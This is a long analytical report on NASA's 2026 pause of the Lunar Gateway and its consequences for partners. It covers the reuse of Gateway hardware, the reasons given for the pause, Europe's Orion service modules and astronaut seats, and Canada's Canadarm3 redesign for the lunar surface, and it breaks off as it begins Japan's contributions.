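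In August 2026 NASA and Northrop Grumman announced that they would reuse some of this work in three Lunar Infrastructure Demo missions. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* says the missions will test power, temperature control and communications equipment through the extreme cold of the lunar night. *NASA's canceled lunar space station tech will help build the Artemis moon base* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the company will adapt HALO's electrical and mechanical components for them. NASA expects the missions to begin during the first phase of the base, which runs into 2029. Neither NASA nor the company said what the conversion would cost, so it is unclear how much of the $1.9 billion NASA has salvaged.

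NASA plans to send Gateway's power and propulsion element to Mars as part of Space Reactor-1 Freedom, an uncrewed mission that would launch in late 2028 and carry small helicopters to the planet. The spacecraft would test nuclear electric propulsion, in which a reactor generates electricity to drive the thrusters. Moon Monday concluded that reusing the module this way "effectively kills the Gateway as originally planned". A future administration that wanted to resume Gateway would have to build a replacement to power and propel the station.

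NASA also has a weaker legal case for spending Gateway money on the Mars mission than on the Moon base. The July law provided that money for human presence around or on the Moon. NASA can argue that equipment for a lunar base serves that goal, but it would struggle to argue the same for an uncrewed flight to Mars. It would need clearer approval from Congress to spend Gateway money on that mission.

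### The case for stopping Gateway

The strongest argument for cancelling was Gateway's delay. The NASA Office of Inspector General projected that Northrop Grumman would not have delivered HALO until July 2031, three years after the company's own estimate. NASA would then have had to join HALO to the power module, launch the pair and wait about ten months for them to reach lunar orbit. On that basis, Gateway would not have opened before 2032.

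The projection extrapolates from a year and a half of the contractor's schedule reports, so the exact date is uncertain. NASA objected that the memorandum's forecasts relied on "outdated architectural assumptions". But Gateway's schedules had been unrealistic for years. NASA's 2021 contract aimed for a launch in November 2024, although several analyses gave that date less than a 1 percent chance. An independent review board later gave a revised date of October 2025 a zero percent chance.

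NASA was responsible for part of this delay. It bought HALO before it had finished defining what the station needed, and in 2020 it decided to launch the module together with the power element, which raised fears that the pair would be too heavy for any commercial rocket. The review board thought unrealistic schedules might be leading engineers to make worse decisions. The record supports the view that Gateway was badly late, but it also gives partners grounds to complain about how NASA ran the programme.

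Isaacman put more weight on corrosion. He told the House in April that the only two habitable modules "delivered" were both corroded, which would have delayed the station, probably beyond 2030. The inspector general confirms widespread corrosion in HALO, whose main structure Thales Alenia Space had built in Italy. Starlust's *NASA's Lunar Gateway controversy grows as module manufacturer downplays Isaacman's corrosion claims* quotes an ESA spokesperson saying the likely cause was a combination of forging, surface treatment and material properties. ESA had found similar but less severe corrosion in I-Hab and had set up a team to solve it. ESA also said it had not yet shipped I-Hab to NASA, which contradicts Isaacman's claim that it had been delivered.

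The corrosion was real, but it explains only a small part of the delay. It moved Northrop Grumman's estimated delivery date by six months, although repairs could have taken longer than the company expected. It also doesn't explain why the White House wanted to end Gateway in May 2025. The stated reasons then were cost and a preference for flying straight to the lunar surface.

Cost is a weaker argument for the pause than it first appears. Payload's *Watchdogs Find Faults with Artemis IV Vehicles in Back-to-Back Reports* cites an official estimate of $5.3 billion for Gateway's first two modules alone, but the base will cost several times as much. Isaacman did not present the change as a saving. He said NASA had enough money overall and "this is just where we choose to concentrate our resources".

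Critics could fairly call Gateway an expensive stop on the way to the surface. NASA at first planned to have the station's first modules ready in 2024 for possible use on the first landing, but by 2023 it intended Orion to dock directly with the lander on that mission. The new plan extends this to every landing. Gateway also constrained the lander companies, whose vehicles had to reach its unusual orbit. Without the station, they can choose a more convenient place to meet Orion.

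The race with China made these objections more urgent. China aims to land astronauts by 2030 and to build a base in the following years. When Isaacman announced his changes to Artemis, he spoke of "credible competition from our greatest geopolitical adversary". Yet Gateway was not delaying the first American landing, because NASA had already removed the station from that mission's plan. According to Moon Monday, most of the remaining difficulty lay with the landers, which SpaceX and Blue Origin still have to refuel in space and test without a crew.

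The competition with China is a better reason to favour the base over the station in later years. NASA had limited staff as well as money. GAO's *NASA* (2026), the yearly review of the agency's major projects by Congress's audit office, reports that NASA cut about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 percent of its workforce, and that this affected 25 of its 36 major projects. These limits gave NASA good reason not to build a station in orbit and a base on the lunar surface at the same time.

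### What Gateway did for the partnership

The best defence of Gateway was political. Even as a second-best route to the Moon, the station could be worth building if it kept allies committed to Artemis for decades. It gave Europe, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates each a distinct part of the station, and most of their promised seats were for flights to it. The station partners also had places on its management boards and the backing of a treaty.

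Supporters of the base can reasonably reply that allies could have had a similar stake on the surface, and that a station opening in 2032 would have been a long wait anyway. But that reply depends on NASA finding the allies new work. Payload reported that NASA promised at Ignition to "leverage international partner commitments" for the base. Equipment designed for weightlessness would be hard to use there, and other items would need more time and money. NASA announced the base without saying what would happen to the partners' Gateway contributions, and it named no new roles for the partners beyond the surface hardware they had already agreed to supply.

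## Europe: Orion service modules and Gateway modules for three seats

Europe promised NASA service modules for Orion and parts for Gateway in return for three seats. NASA still needs the service modules but no longer wants the Gateway parts. NASA paused Gateway in March 2026, which left European astronauts without a station to fly to and opened all three seats to renegotiation. In June NASA put a European, Luca Parmitano, on the crew of Artemis III, but that mission is now a test in Earth orbit. In the talks, ESA wants a flight to the lunar surface.

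### Why every Orion flight needs a new European module

The European Service Module (ESM) is a cylinder about four metres wide and high that sits under Orion's crew cabin. At launch it makes up roughly three-fifths of the spacecraft's mass. According to Airbus' *Dream bigger. Go further* (2026), it carries 8.6 tonnes of fuel, a main engine, 32 smaller thrusters, and the crew's water, oxygen and nitrogen. Its four solar wings generate the electricity.

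On Artemis II, the service module's main engine sent the crew towards the Moon about 25 hours after launch. The burn was so accurate that the mission could skip two of its planned course corrections, according to ESA's *European Service Module team meets Artemis II crew* (2026). Engineers from ESA and Airbus monitored the module around the clock from a control room in the Netherlands, so NASA relies on Europeans during a flight as well as before it.

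The service module burns up in the atmosphere at the end of each mission, and only the cabin returns to Earth. NASA therefore needs a new service module for every flight. As long as Orion keeps flying, Europe has something to trade, whereas it could deliver each Gateway part only once.

### What each of the six modules paid for

Of ESA's six service modules, four go towards the International Space Station's running costs and two towards the seats.

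| Module | Mission | Pays for | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-1 | Artemis I, November 2022 | Station running costs | Flown |
| ESM-2 | Artemis II, April 2026 | Station running costs | Flown |
| ESM-3 | Artemis III, planned for 2027 | Station running costs | In Florida, being tested |
| ESM-4 | Artemis IV, planned for 2028 | Seats | In Florida since late 2025 |
| ESM-5 | Artemis V, planned for 2028 | Seats | In production, due to ship in 2027 |
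| ESM-6 | Flight spare | Station running costs | In production, due to ship in 2028 |

The last column combines Airbus's account from February with the one ESA (2026) gave in June. The split among the last three modules is inferred from two sources. European Spaceflight reports that one of them goes towards station costs but doesn't specify which. ESA's *Three more service modules for Artemis to be built in Europe* describes the first two, ESM-4 and ESM-5, as Europe's contribution to Gateway, which leaves ESM-6 for the station.

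Europe has already received much of the benefit from the station modules. ESA astronauts live and work on the International Space Station, and France's Sophie Adenot was there in June 2026. European Spaceflight judged in May 2025 that Europe's contribution to operating costs was mostly secure until the station closes in 2030, even if NASA retired Orion early. Pausing Gateway did not affect this part of the deal.

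ESA signed a contract worth around €250 million for ESM-3 in May 2020, according to SatNews' *Airbus Receives ESA Contract for Third ESM for NASA’s Orion Spacecraft* (2020). In February 2021 it ordered ESM-4, ESM-5 and ESM-6 from Airbus for €650 million, or about €217 million each. SpaceNews described the 2021 order as a firm, fixed-price contract, so Airbus would pay for any cost overrun.

At that price, ESA pays Airbus about €433 million for the two modules that count towards seats. This figure is not the modules' value in the barter.

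Airbus puts ESA's total investment in Orion at about €2 billion. If that figure covers all six modules, roughly €1.1 billion went on developing the design and building the first two. The service module is a good item to barter because Europe has already paid for development and can supply another fairly cheaply, while NASA would have to pay for a new design or a new supplier to do without one.

In early 2021 ESA expected to deliver ESM-3 in October 2022, but the module did not leave Bremen until August 2024. NASA's plans for it slipped further, from a landing in 2024 when ESA ordered the module to the test in Earth orbit in 2027.

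### The module that changed missions

ESM-4 shows why Orion hardware was a safer investment than Gateway hardware. When the module was ready to leave Bremen in November 2025, Airbus (2025) said it would carry astronauts to Gateway to live and work there. Orion was also to deliver I-Hab on that flight, according to *ESA ships Artemis 4 Orion service module to NASA*. By February 2026 NASA had made Artemis IV the first Artemis landing mission, and Airbus was describing ESM-4 as the module that would return people to the lunar surface.

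NASA can use the service module for either mission because Orion needs propulsion and air wherever it goes. I-Hab lost its planned rocket and later the station it was designed to join.

The change also gives Europe a good argument in the negotiations. ESM-4 and ESM-5 were part of what Europe agreed to supply in exchange for three flights to Gateway. NASA has cancelled Gateway but still plans to use both modules on the two landings it wants in 2028. NASA would find it hard to keep the modules and maintain that it owes Europe nothing. If ESA's agreement resembles Canada's, NASA must at least give "appropriate recognition" to work Europe has already done.

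### Three parts for a station that NASA stopped building

I-Hab was Europe's largest commitment to the station itself. Crews would have lived and worked in it, and Japan was to supply much of the equipment inside. Lunar View, the refuelling module, was also to hold supplies. Lunar Link was to let Gateway communicate with astronauts and machines on the lunar surface.

A week after NASA announced the pause, AFP reported in The Standard that some of Europe's components were already built and others were still in development. Enough of I-Hab existed for ESA to have found corrosion in the metal, but it had not passed its critical design review, the last big check of a design before full-scale manufacturing.

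I-Hab's design was unfinished, so ESA had not yet paid for all of its manufacturing, which limited the loss. But a half-developed habitat is harder to sell or reuse than a finished one, because another customer would have to pay to complete it and would probably want to change it first.

ESA had been on notice since the White House's budget request of May 2025. At its ministerial conference in Bremen that November, the agency proposed, as a fallback, to study turning the service module into an "autonomous modular cargo tug", a robotic craft for moving cargo in space, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA to Repurpose European Service Module and Earth Return Orbiter*. *Europe passes record-breaking space budget while NASA hit with deep cuts* reported that ESA planned to continue developing its Gateway components.

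So ESA prepared an alternative for the hardware that NASA kept, while continuing to build what NASA dropped. This was a reasonable decision at the time, because Congress had funded Gateway and slowing work might have given NASA another reason to cancel the station. A partner that stops building because it fears cancellation can also break its own promises.

### From three named flights to a negotiation

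In early 2021, David Parker, then ESA's director of human and robotic exploration, said that Europe had secured three seats through its part in Gateway. The 2020 agreement did not name missions, but by May 2025 two of the seats were confirmed for Artemis IV and V, according to European Spaceflight. ESA was trying to use the third for a lunar landing.

Aschbacher announced at the Bremen conference that the seats would go to astronauts from Germany, France and Italy. Germany would have the first flight, in recognition of its contributions to ESA's exploration programmes. ESA's members pay different amounts, so the order of the flights was part of a bargain within Europe as well as with NASA.

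That plan lasted four months. When Aschbacher called for talks on the seats after the pause, he asked how many Europe would get on the surface and "what is the countervalue that Europe needs to bring". He assumed that Europe might have to contribute more for a flight to the surface and could not simply exchange one seat for another.

In negotiating what Europe should provide for its seats, NASA can argue that a landing is worth more than a visit to an orbiting station, and that it will not receive the Gateway modules that made up much of Europe's contribution. ESA can reply that it was ready to deliver them and that NASA changed the plan. The negotiators have to decide who should bear the cost of hardware that Europe built in good faith and NASA no longer needs.

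Seats on the first landings will also be scarce. Orion carries four people, NASA will want places for its own astronauts, and Japan has already been promised two flights to the surface.

### Parmitano's flight on Artemis III

NASA announced the Artemis III crew on 9 June 2026. Parmitano, an Italian air force colonel who has spent 366 days in space, will be the pilot, and the other three crew members are American. They are due to launch in mid-2027 and try to dock Orion with prototypes of the landers that Blue Origin and SpaceX are building. Europe is also supplying ESM-3, the service module that will propel Orion.

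Germany had expected the first European flight. ESA said that the redesigned mission "required a specific profile" and that Parmitano's experience as a test pilot was decisive. This is plausible. European Spaceflight's *Italy Skips Crew Allocation Queue Thanks to Astronaut’s Test Pilot Experience* examined the three other ESA astronauts with comparable experience and found that Adenot was already on the space station and the other two were reservists, who were probably not eligible.

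NASA's change of plan therefore upset the order ESA's members had agreed. A German could still be the first European to reach the Moon, since Artemis III will stay close to Earth. But Aschbacher no longer treats the November order as binding. He said on 11 June that the three flights "were valid for the announcement in Bremen at that time". He added that ESA now had to start negotiating what came next.

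It is unclear whether Parmitano's flight uses up one of the three seats. European Spaceflight treated it as the first of ESA's Artemis seats, which Italy received out of turn, but Aschbacher called it "part of the negotiation process as the first step", according to SpaceNews' *ESA astronaut assignment on Artemis 3 part of negotiations*. ESA did not mention the 2020 agreement in its press release on the assignment or say which contribution earned the seat.

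Aschbacher's version suggests that the original total of three seats no longer applies and that NASA and ESA will agree on a new one. In that case, they have not yet settled how much the flight counts against what Europe is owed, and NASA could still cite it later as something Europe has already received.

If the flight counts toward Europe's three seats, ESA has given up one of three trips to lunar orbit for a trip to low Earth orbit, where its astronauts have been flying for decades. If it doesn't count, NASA has given Europe something extra while the talks continue. Either way, Parmitano will learn to fly Orion and dock it with a lander, which could help ESA argue for a place on a later crew.

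The assignment seems to have come together quickly. "This was not clear at all just a couple of weeks ago," Aschbacher said. NASA had promised Europe seats in a binding agreement in 2020, but it assigned a European to a crew only after a few weeks of talks. This suggests that NASA made the assignment more because of what it wanted in 2026 than because of what it had signed.

### The search for a surface seat

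ESA wants its next flight to go to the Moon's surface. ABC Color's *La ESA negocia con la NASA enviar a un astronauta europeo* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, said in June that ESA was negotiating for a place on Artemis IV. This was one of two missions on which ESA already had a confirmed seat, but its destination had changed from Gateway to the surface.

ESA had not secured that seat by June. Aschbacher told TVP World that the talks looked "very, very promising", but he also said that they were only beginning and that he hoped for clarity by the end of the year. He listed several things Europe might offer:

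- cargo deliveries by Argonaut, a lander that ESA is developing to carry about 1.5 tonnes
- communications and navigation from Moonlight, a planned group of satellites around the Moon
- rovers and robots for the surface
- a way of bringing cargo back from the Moon
- more Orion service modules

Of what Europe would offer for a seat in 2028, only the service module exists and has flown with a crew. Most of the offer would be promises to finish new hardware, which NASA would have to wait for.

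The outcome now depends partly on European governments. ESA (2026) reported in October that its members were preparing an exploration plan for a ministerial meeting in Rome on 15 December, and that the main funding decisions would follow at the full ministerial conference in 2028. Governments are unlikely to approve large new contributions without knowing what seats they would earn, and NASA has little reason to commit seats before it knows what Europe will contribute. Italy has gone ahead with a separate agreement to build a habitat for the Moon base, as Parsonson (2026) reported in September in *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts*.

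### What ESA did with the stranded parts

ESA's member states discussed the Gateway hardware at the June Council meeting. European Spaceflight's *ESA Details Next Steps for Agency’s Gateway Contributions* reported that ESA decided to continue most of the work while it studied other uses. Daniel Neuenschwander, who now runs exploration at ESA, explained the plan for each part.

I-Hab will continue to its critical design review, after which ESA will assess whether it can use the module elsewhere. This is reasonable because a complete design is easier to adapt or offer to another partner than an unfinished one, and the review comes before the most expensive stage of manufacturing, so ESA can still stop. But until then ESA will keep spending money on a design for a station that nobody is building. A habitat for the lunar surface has to cope with gravity and dust, so ESA could easily conclude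 that it should start again.

ESA will slow down Lunar View but keep the technologies it needs for deep-space exploration. Refuelling a spacecraft in orbit would be useful on many missions, whether or not Gateway flies. Europe would save knowledge and components, but it may never complete the module.

Lunar Link has the best prospects because, even with Gateway paused, astronauts at a Moon base will need to communicate with Earth and with one another. Neuenschwander said it could become a standalone communications system or part of Moonlight. It would need another platform in orbit and another source of power, because Gateway was to provide both.

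None of these options restores Europe's seats. If ESA puts Lunar Link on a Moonlight satellite, it saves some of the money but still has to persuade NASA that the service deserves a flight. The hardware's salvage value is therefore separate from its value as payment for seats, and the pause reduced both. ESA has also proposed redirecting €260 million from exploration programmes in which American decisions have freed up funds (Parsonson, 2026, *ESA to Redirect €260M From Existing Programmes to Fund New Exploration Projects*).

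### Was Europe left empty-handed?

In the week of the pause, Payload described Europe in a headline as "left holding the bag", which was fair for the Gateway modules. Europe had spent heavily on three items for a single customer, which then withdrew. No one has identified any right Europe had to a substitute flight, and more than five years after the agreement, none of its astronauts had flown on Artemis.

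But it is too strong as a description of the whole bundle. Europe received access to the International Space Station in return for its first service modules. NASA still has a use for the two modules that were meant to earn Europe seats. Parmitano has a place on a crew, but his mission is less ambitious than the ones Europe was promised.

In May 2025, European Spaceflight wrote that any chance of a European joining a mission to the Moon "seems to have vanished". Congress then saved Orion for at least two more flights, which kept alive the prospect of a European seat. Europe lost far more on what it had built for Gateway than on what it had built for Orion.

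### How much bargaining power the service module gives Europe

Many Europeans believe that the service module kept them in Artemis. Parmitano called it "indispensable" when speaking to reporters about his assignment, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Aschbacher said that NASA had been "asking for more service modules" and that ESA was discussing a seventh and an eighth with industry. Aviation Week's *Europe Plans More European Service Module Purchases* reported that by the autumn ESA was looking to order these modules to deepen cooperation with the United States.

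Aschbacher says NASA is interested in more modules, which is good evidence that Europe still has something NASA wants. But he has a strong reason to stress Europe's importance while he is negotiating. NASA's interest also doesn't prove that it gave Parmitano his seat because of the module. His skills explain why ESA chose him over a German, but not why NASA gave the seat to a European at all. NASA may have offered it in exchange for future modules, to make amends for the pause, or to keep Europe interested in the Moon base. It may have had more than one of these motives, and the public record doesn't show which.

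The module also gives Europe less power than the word "indispensable" implies. ESM-3 and ESM-4 are already in Florida, so NASA has the hardware for its next test flight and its first landing. Europe could in theory delay ESM-5, which NASA needs for the second landing, or withdraw the engineers who help run the module in flight. Either step would endanger an American crewed mission, probably break Europe's commitments, and damage the reputation for reliability that Aschbacher repeatedly cites. ESA has shown no sign of considering either.

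Europe could more realistically gain influence through the next order. It has no duty to supply a seventh service module, so it can ask for a specific seat in return without threatening to break its existing commitments. This influence depends on how much NASA needs Orion after the fifth Artemis mission.

### If NASA moves on from Orion

ESM-4, ESM-5 and ESM-6 would have had no flights if Congress had not funded Artemis IV and V. Those three include both of the service modules that were meant to be exchanged for seats. Nobody has guaranteed that Orion will keep flying long after those missions.

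NASA has discussed buying its later trips to the Moon as a commercial service. SpaceNews reported that after Artemis V the main contractors for Orion and SLS might own their vehicles and sell flights to NASA, instead of handing them over. This would be a problem for ESA even if Orion kept flying. If Lockheed Martin, which builds the rest of Orion, sold complete flights, it would need the European service module but would have no NASA seats to trade for it. It might prefer to buy modules from Airbus for cash, which would benefit Airbus but earn no flights for Europe's astronauts.

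The agencies could solve this if NASA required the European module in its contract and credited ESA for it. But they would need a new agreement to do this, and Lockheed Martin might resist letting NASA choose its supplier. A rival company with a different capsule would have no use for the module.

Ordering two more modules would therefore expose Europe to a familiar risk. The six modules ESA has already agreed to build cover every mission through Artemis V and include a spare, so the new ones would be for flights that NASA might give to another vehicle. ESA would have to commit about €430 million, at 2021 prices, years before those flights. If NASA did choose another vehicle, ESA could try to turn the modules into cargo tugs, but in November 2025 it made that plan conditional on the "international context", which European Spaceflight took to mean whether anyone would need such a vehicle.

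## Canada: a robotic arm for two flights, one flown before the arm was built

Canada promised NASA Canadarm3, a robotic system for the outside of Gateway, in return for one seat on Artemis II and one on a later flight to the station. Jeremy Hansen took the first seat in April 2026, when the arm was still a design. The second flight no longer has a station to visit, and Canada is paying to redesign the arm for the lunar surface.

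### What Canada agreed to build

Canada was the first country to join the United States in Gateway when its prime minister committed to the project in February 2019, 20 months before Europe signed. Robotics was the obvious contribution, because Canadian arms had flown on 90 Space Shuttle missions and Canadarm2 had operated on the International Space Station since 2001.

Canadarm3 was to consist of a large arm, a smaller and more dexterous one, and a set of tools. The large arm would move end over end along the station, plugging its "hand" into fittings that supplied power and data. It would capture visiting spacecraft, move modules, make repairs and help astronauts on spacewalks. Crews would live on Gateway for only part of the year, so the arm would have to do much of this work autonomously, with operators in Canada.

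In exchange for the arm, Canada secured time for its research aboard the station as well as the two seats, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *Significant investments to further propel Canadian space exploration* (2023).

The Canadian Space Agency hired MDA Space, the Ontario company that built Canadarm2, and paid it in stages. The first contract, worth C$22.8 million, covered the technical requirements, according to the agency's *A Canadian astronaut will fly to the Moon* (2020). In March 2022 the agency announced C$268.9 million for preliminary design and some components (Canadian Space Agency, 2022). The largest contract, worth C$999.8 million, followed in June 2024, with the arm's launch planned for no earlier than 2029, according to the agency's *Canada begins detailed design, construction and testing of Canadarm3 for Gateway* (2024). The agency also gave MDA C$35.3 million to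 design the fittings on Gateway's modules.

These four contracts total about C$1.33 billion. Boucher puts Canada's whole stake in Gateway and the arm at $1.68 billion, presumably in Canadian dollars. The difference may cover the agency's own costs and the research it planned for the station.

In 2020 the Canadian government estimated that the robotics work would add as much as C$135 million a year to GDP and support about 1,300 jobs over ten years. Most of that benefit would come from building the arm, whether or not it flew. This helps explain why Canada kept the contract going after NASA paused the station.

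### Why NASA paid first

When the two countries announced the deal in December 2020, NASA planned to fly Artemis II in 2023 and expected the arm at Gateway in 2026. Artemis II flew in 2026, and by then the arm was due in 2029 at the earliest. Both had slipped by about three years, so the gap between Canada's first flight and the arm's delivery came from the original plan rather than from delays to the arm.

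Neither government's announcement explained why NASA agreed to this order, but NASA had several likely reasons. In early 2019 it had no foreign partner committed to Gateway, and Canada's decision made the station look more like a successor to the International Space Station. Canada was also taking on a decade of spending, which is easier to defend to voters if an astronaut flies early. NASA probably gave up little by offering the seat, because Orion carries four people and Artemis II was going to fly anyway.

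NASA also took little risk that Canada would accept the flight and then abandon the arm. Canada had a long record of supplying robotics for American spacecraft, and it had signed a binding agreement. If it withdrew, it would have to hand over whatever hardware the programme needed.

NASA assigned Hansen to Artemis II in 2023. He flew from 1 to 10 April 2026 and became the first non-American to take part in a lunar mission, according to the Canadian Space Agency (2026). He and his crewmates travelled farther from Earth than anyone before them. Payload's *MDA Space Will ‘Repurpose’ Canadarm3 For Lunar Surface* describes his seat as "essentially paid for" by the arm's contract, although MDA had not yet finished designing the arm.

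The Gateway pause came eight days before launch and did not affect Hansen's place on Artemis II. The flight didn't need Gateway, and replacing a trained crew member that late would have disrupted NASA's own mission. Canada's second seat was for a flight to Gateway, so the pause left it without a destination.

### Redesigning the arm for the lunar surface

Canada had known for ten months that Gateway might be cancelled. After the White House proposed ending the station, the Canadian Space Agency said it was discussing the implications with NASA and other partners (Wall, *Canada Reviewing Impact Of Trump’s NASA Cuts*). But the agency kept its lunar plans, and its planned spending for 2025–26 was a record C$834 million, according to SpaceQ.

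The Canadian Space Agency published its *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) on 13 March, eleven days before the pause. The agency still planned to send the arm to Gateway. It expected to reach a critical design milestone in early 2027 and to deliver the fittings for the station's modules the same year.

It also listed five priority risks: ageing infrastructure, climate-related costs, resource management, talent and cybersecurity. Losing a partner's programme was not among them. The list came from a 2024–25 review, and the agency was updating it. But a billion-dollar contract depended on a station that the White House had already tried to cancel, and the agency should have disclosed that risk to Parliament in the plan.

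Lisa Campbell, the agency's president, told Reevely (2026), in *Canada’s space industry faces its moment of truth*, that she had spoken to NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, before the announcement of the pause and knew what was coming. MDA did not know, and its chief executive, Mike Greenley, had heard strong rumours both that Isaacman would pause the station and that he would not mention it.

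MDA kept working because its contract is with the Canadian Space Agency, not NASA. This protected the company from NASA's decision but left the Canadian government paying for an arm that had no station to go on. *NASA halts Lunar Gateway space station* (Reevely, 2026) reports that, the day after the pause, MDA suggested the technology might have other buyers.

Greenley proposed finishing the design for the lunar surface instead. Unlike an arm in orbit, one on the Moon must support its own weight as well as its load, so it needs different joints and motors. It must also cope with more dust, although MDA had already allowed for some because spacecraft returning from the surface would have carried it to Gateway. The control system should transfer more easily, since signals from Earth take about as long to reach either place.

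He called the changes "very adaptable". He was also trying to save his company's contract, but the timing supports him. MDA had completed the preliminary design but had not reached the critical design stage, so it could change the joints on paper instead of rebuilding a finished arm. The fittings for Gateway's modules will probably be harder to reuse, because no one is assembling the modules they were designed for.

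The two sides were still discussing the arm's future in May, according to Aviation Week's *MDA Space Proceeds With Canadarm3 Work Amid Reset Talks* (2026). On 6 August the agency announced that it intended to use its investment in the arm for work on the lunar surface. It would also consider commercial uses, including space stations in low Earth orbit, according to SpaceQ's *Canadian Space Agency confirms continuation of Canadarm3 space robotics program*. The industry minister, Mélanie Joly, defended the decision by saying that space exploration creates jobs and attracts investment. MDA Space (2026) welcomed the decision but cautioned investors that its expectations assumed further progress on Artemis and continued government funding.

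On 8 December MDA announced that the agency had approved its plan. The company will keep the full value of its C$1 billion contract and will design, build and test the arm for the lunar surface, according to *MDA Space’s Canadarm3 will help build moon base* (McLauchlan, 2026). It is unclear what the arm will be mounted on, or who will carry it to the Moon and when.

The unchanged contract value may also be too low, because MDA has already spent part of the money on a version for orbit, and a surface arm needs stronger joints and a new mounting. Canada may have to accept a smaller system than the two arms and tools it ordered, or find more money. The agency's plan, written before the change, shows its total spending falling from C$914 million in 2026–27 to C$476 million in 2028–29, partly because spending on the arm was due to decline.

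Commercial stations offer another market. By 2024 two proposed stations, Axiom and Starlab, had chosen Canadian robotics, and MDA was selling products based on Canadarm technology. An arm for a station in orbit would need less redesign than one for the Moon. But MDA would receive the revenue, and the sales would not earn a Canadian astronaut a flight from NASA.

### How much Canada had at risk

Canada's exposure is what it would have lost if the project had ended for good when Hansen landed on 10 April 2026. This equals its contributions up to that date, minus the value of his flight and anything it could salvage from the arm. The contract values in the table are public, but the spending column is an estimate.

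| Work by MDA | Contract value (C$ million) | Estimated spending by April 2026 (C$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements | 22.8 | 23 |
| Preliminary design | 268.9 | 269 |
| Design of fittings for Gateway | 35.3 | 35 |
| Final design, construction and testing | 999.8 | 350 |
| Total | 1,326.8 | 677 |

The estimate assumes that Canada had paid the three smaller contracts in full. It also assumes even payments on the largest contract over the five years from June 2024, so about 35 percent of that contract would have been paid before April 2026.

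Other figures suggest this is about right. The agency's total spending rose by C$184 million in 2024–25, mainly because of Canadarm3. Payload reported that MDA's robotics business, which also serves other customers, brought in C$99.5 million in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, MDA could have earned at most about C$700 million from the arm in the 21 months since it won the main contract, and probably earned much less.

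Hansen's flight is harder to value because NASA and Canada never published a price. One way to estimate it is to split the C$1,327 million Canada agreed to spend equally between the two flights, assuming they were worth the same and the research time was worth nothing. Each flight is then worth about C$663 million. Canada had spent C$677 million, so by this estimate its exposure was only about C$14 million before counting any salvage value.

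That figure is very rough. If Canada had paid only a quarter of the largest contract by April, it would have been C$86 million ahead. If it had paid half, and Hansen's flight was worth only a third of the package, it would have been C$385 million behind. The estimate also leaves out the agency's own costs. But without the early flight, Canada would have had the full C$677 million at risk, minus whatever it could salvage.

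Delays to the arm also reduced Canada's loss. According to SpaceQ, Canada's spending on Canadarm3 fell in 2023–24, and the agency attributed the drop to changes in Gateway's requirements, supply chain delays and missed milestones. If MDA had met the original 2026 date, Canada would have paid for almost the whole arm by the time NASA paused the station.

### The best deal, or an arm with nowhere to go?

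By April 2026, Canada had received the most of any partner. Its astronaut had flown around the Moon, while Europe, Japan and the United Arab Emirates were still waiting for their first Artemis flights. Canada also still owned a design it could change.

The outlook is less favourable for the money Canada has spent since Hansen landed. By the estimate above, about C$650 million of the main contract remained at that point, and MDA has kept working. Canada is now in the more usual position of paying for hardware years before it might earn a seat. It has no published promise of one, and it no longer has an early flight to offset its spending.

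The early flight may make the second seat harder to get. NASA can argue that it has already flown one Canadian and received no arm, so the two sides are roughly even. Canada can reply that it was building the arm NASA had ordered when NASA cancelled the station, and that its Gateway agreement entitles it to "appropriate recognition" of the work.

On the day MDA announced its approval, NASA (2026) described a new agreement with Italy as its first major partnership since announcing the Moon base. This suggests that Canada had not yet traded its Gateway flight for another. But Canada had committed to finishing the arm, which weakens its position if it hopes to trade the arm for a seat. Its remaining leverage is that it owns the arm and can decide where the arm goes.

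### The utility rover

Canada could also contribute a rover that would carry cargo, survey the ground and support astronauts on the Moon. The rover has an obvious use at a surface base, whereas the arm needs a new design first. *Canadian Lunar Rovers Ready for Next Phase* (Howell, 2026) reports that three Canadian companies, Canadensys, MDA Space and Mission Control, had almost completed their initial studies by November, and that the rover could launch earlier than planned.

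The utility rover is separate from a smaller scientific rover that was due to land in 2029. Canada cancelled the smaller rover's mission in its March 2026 plan to save money, before NASA paused Gateway. It kept the utility rover, with funding it had announced in 2023.

The utility rover is still at the study stage, so Canada could negotiate before paying to build it. It could ask NASA for a seat on a named mission in return for the rover. It could also ask for the flight to come before delivery, as it did with the arm, although NASA has more partners to choose from than it had in 2019.

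### A larger stake in Europe

In November 2025 Canada announced €407.71 million (about C$665 million) in new funding for ESA programmes, about two-thirds the value of the main Canadarm3 contract. Canada is not an ESA member, but it takes part under a cooperation agreement and sits on ESA's council. The Canadian Space Agency presented the money mainly as support for Canadian industry and for technology with civilian and defence uses. Reevely, who interviewed Campbell after the pause, described it as part of Canada's effort to find partners beyond the United States.

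According to the Canadian Space Agency, ESA awards contracts to Canadian companies in proportion to what Canada pays it, and spreads them over many programmes. At least 45 Canadian organisations were due to take part in 2026–27. If ESA cancelled one project, Canada would still have work in the others, whereas most of its Gateway money went into one arm for one station.

ESA may offer Canadians another way into space. Its members have agreed to negotiate with possible partners over one-month missions for professional astronauts, and Boucher thinks these could include Canadians. Canada has also signed an agreement with ESA on sharing sensitive data, which should make it easier for Canadian companies to work on security projects.

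ESA, though, only partly protects Canada against NASA's decisions. It lost its own destination when NASA paused Gateway, and it has no spacecraft that can carry people. The proposed one-month missions would stay in low Earth orbit, so Canada still needs NASA to send another astronaut to the Moon.

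## Japan: life support for Gateway and a rover for the surface

Japan agreed to supply NASA with life support and other equipment for Gateway in return for one flight to the station. In a separate deal, it agreed to build a pressurised rover in return for two landings on the Moon. The pause of Gateway left the equipment without a station, but NASA's plan for the Moon base includes the rover, and Japan still expects its two landings.

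| | Gateway | Lunar surface |
|---|---|---|
| Japan supplies | Life support, cooling pumps, cameras, batteries and one cargo flight | Pressurised rover, with upkeep for up to ten years |
| NASA supplies | One flight to Gateway | Two landings, and delivery of the rover to the Moon |
| Legal basis | Station treaty, 2020 Gateway agreement, 2022 arrangement | 2023 framework agreement, 2024 arrangement |
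| Target date | 2030 for the cargo flight | 2031 for the rover's launch |
| Position in August 2026 | Station paused, no substitute flight named | Rover in basic design, landings still planned |

### Equipment and a cargo flight for one seat

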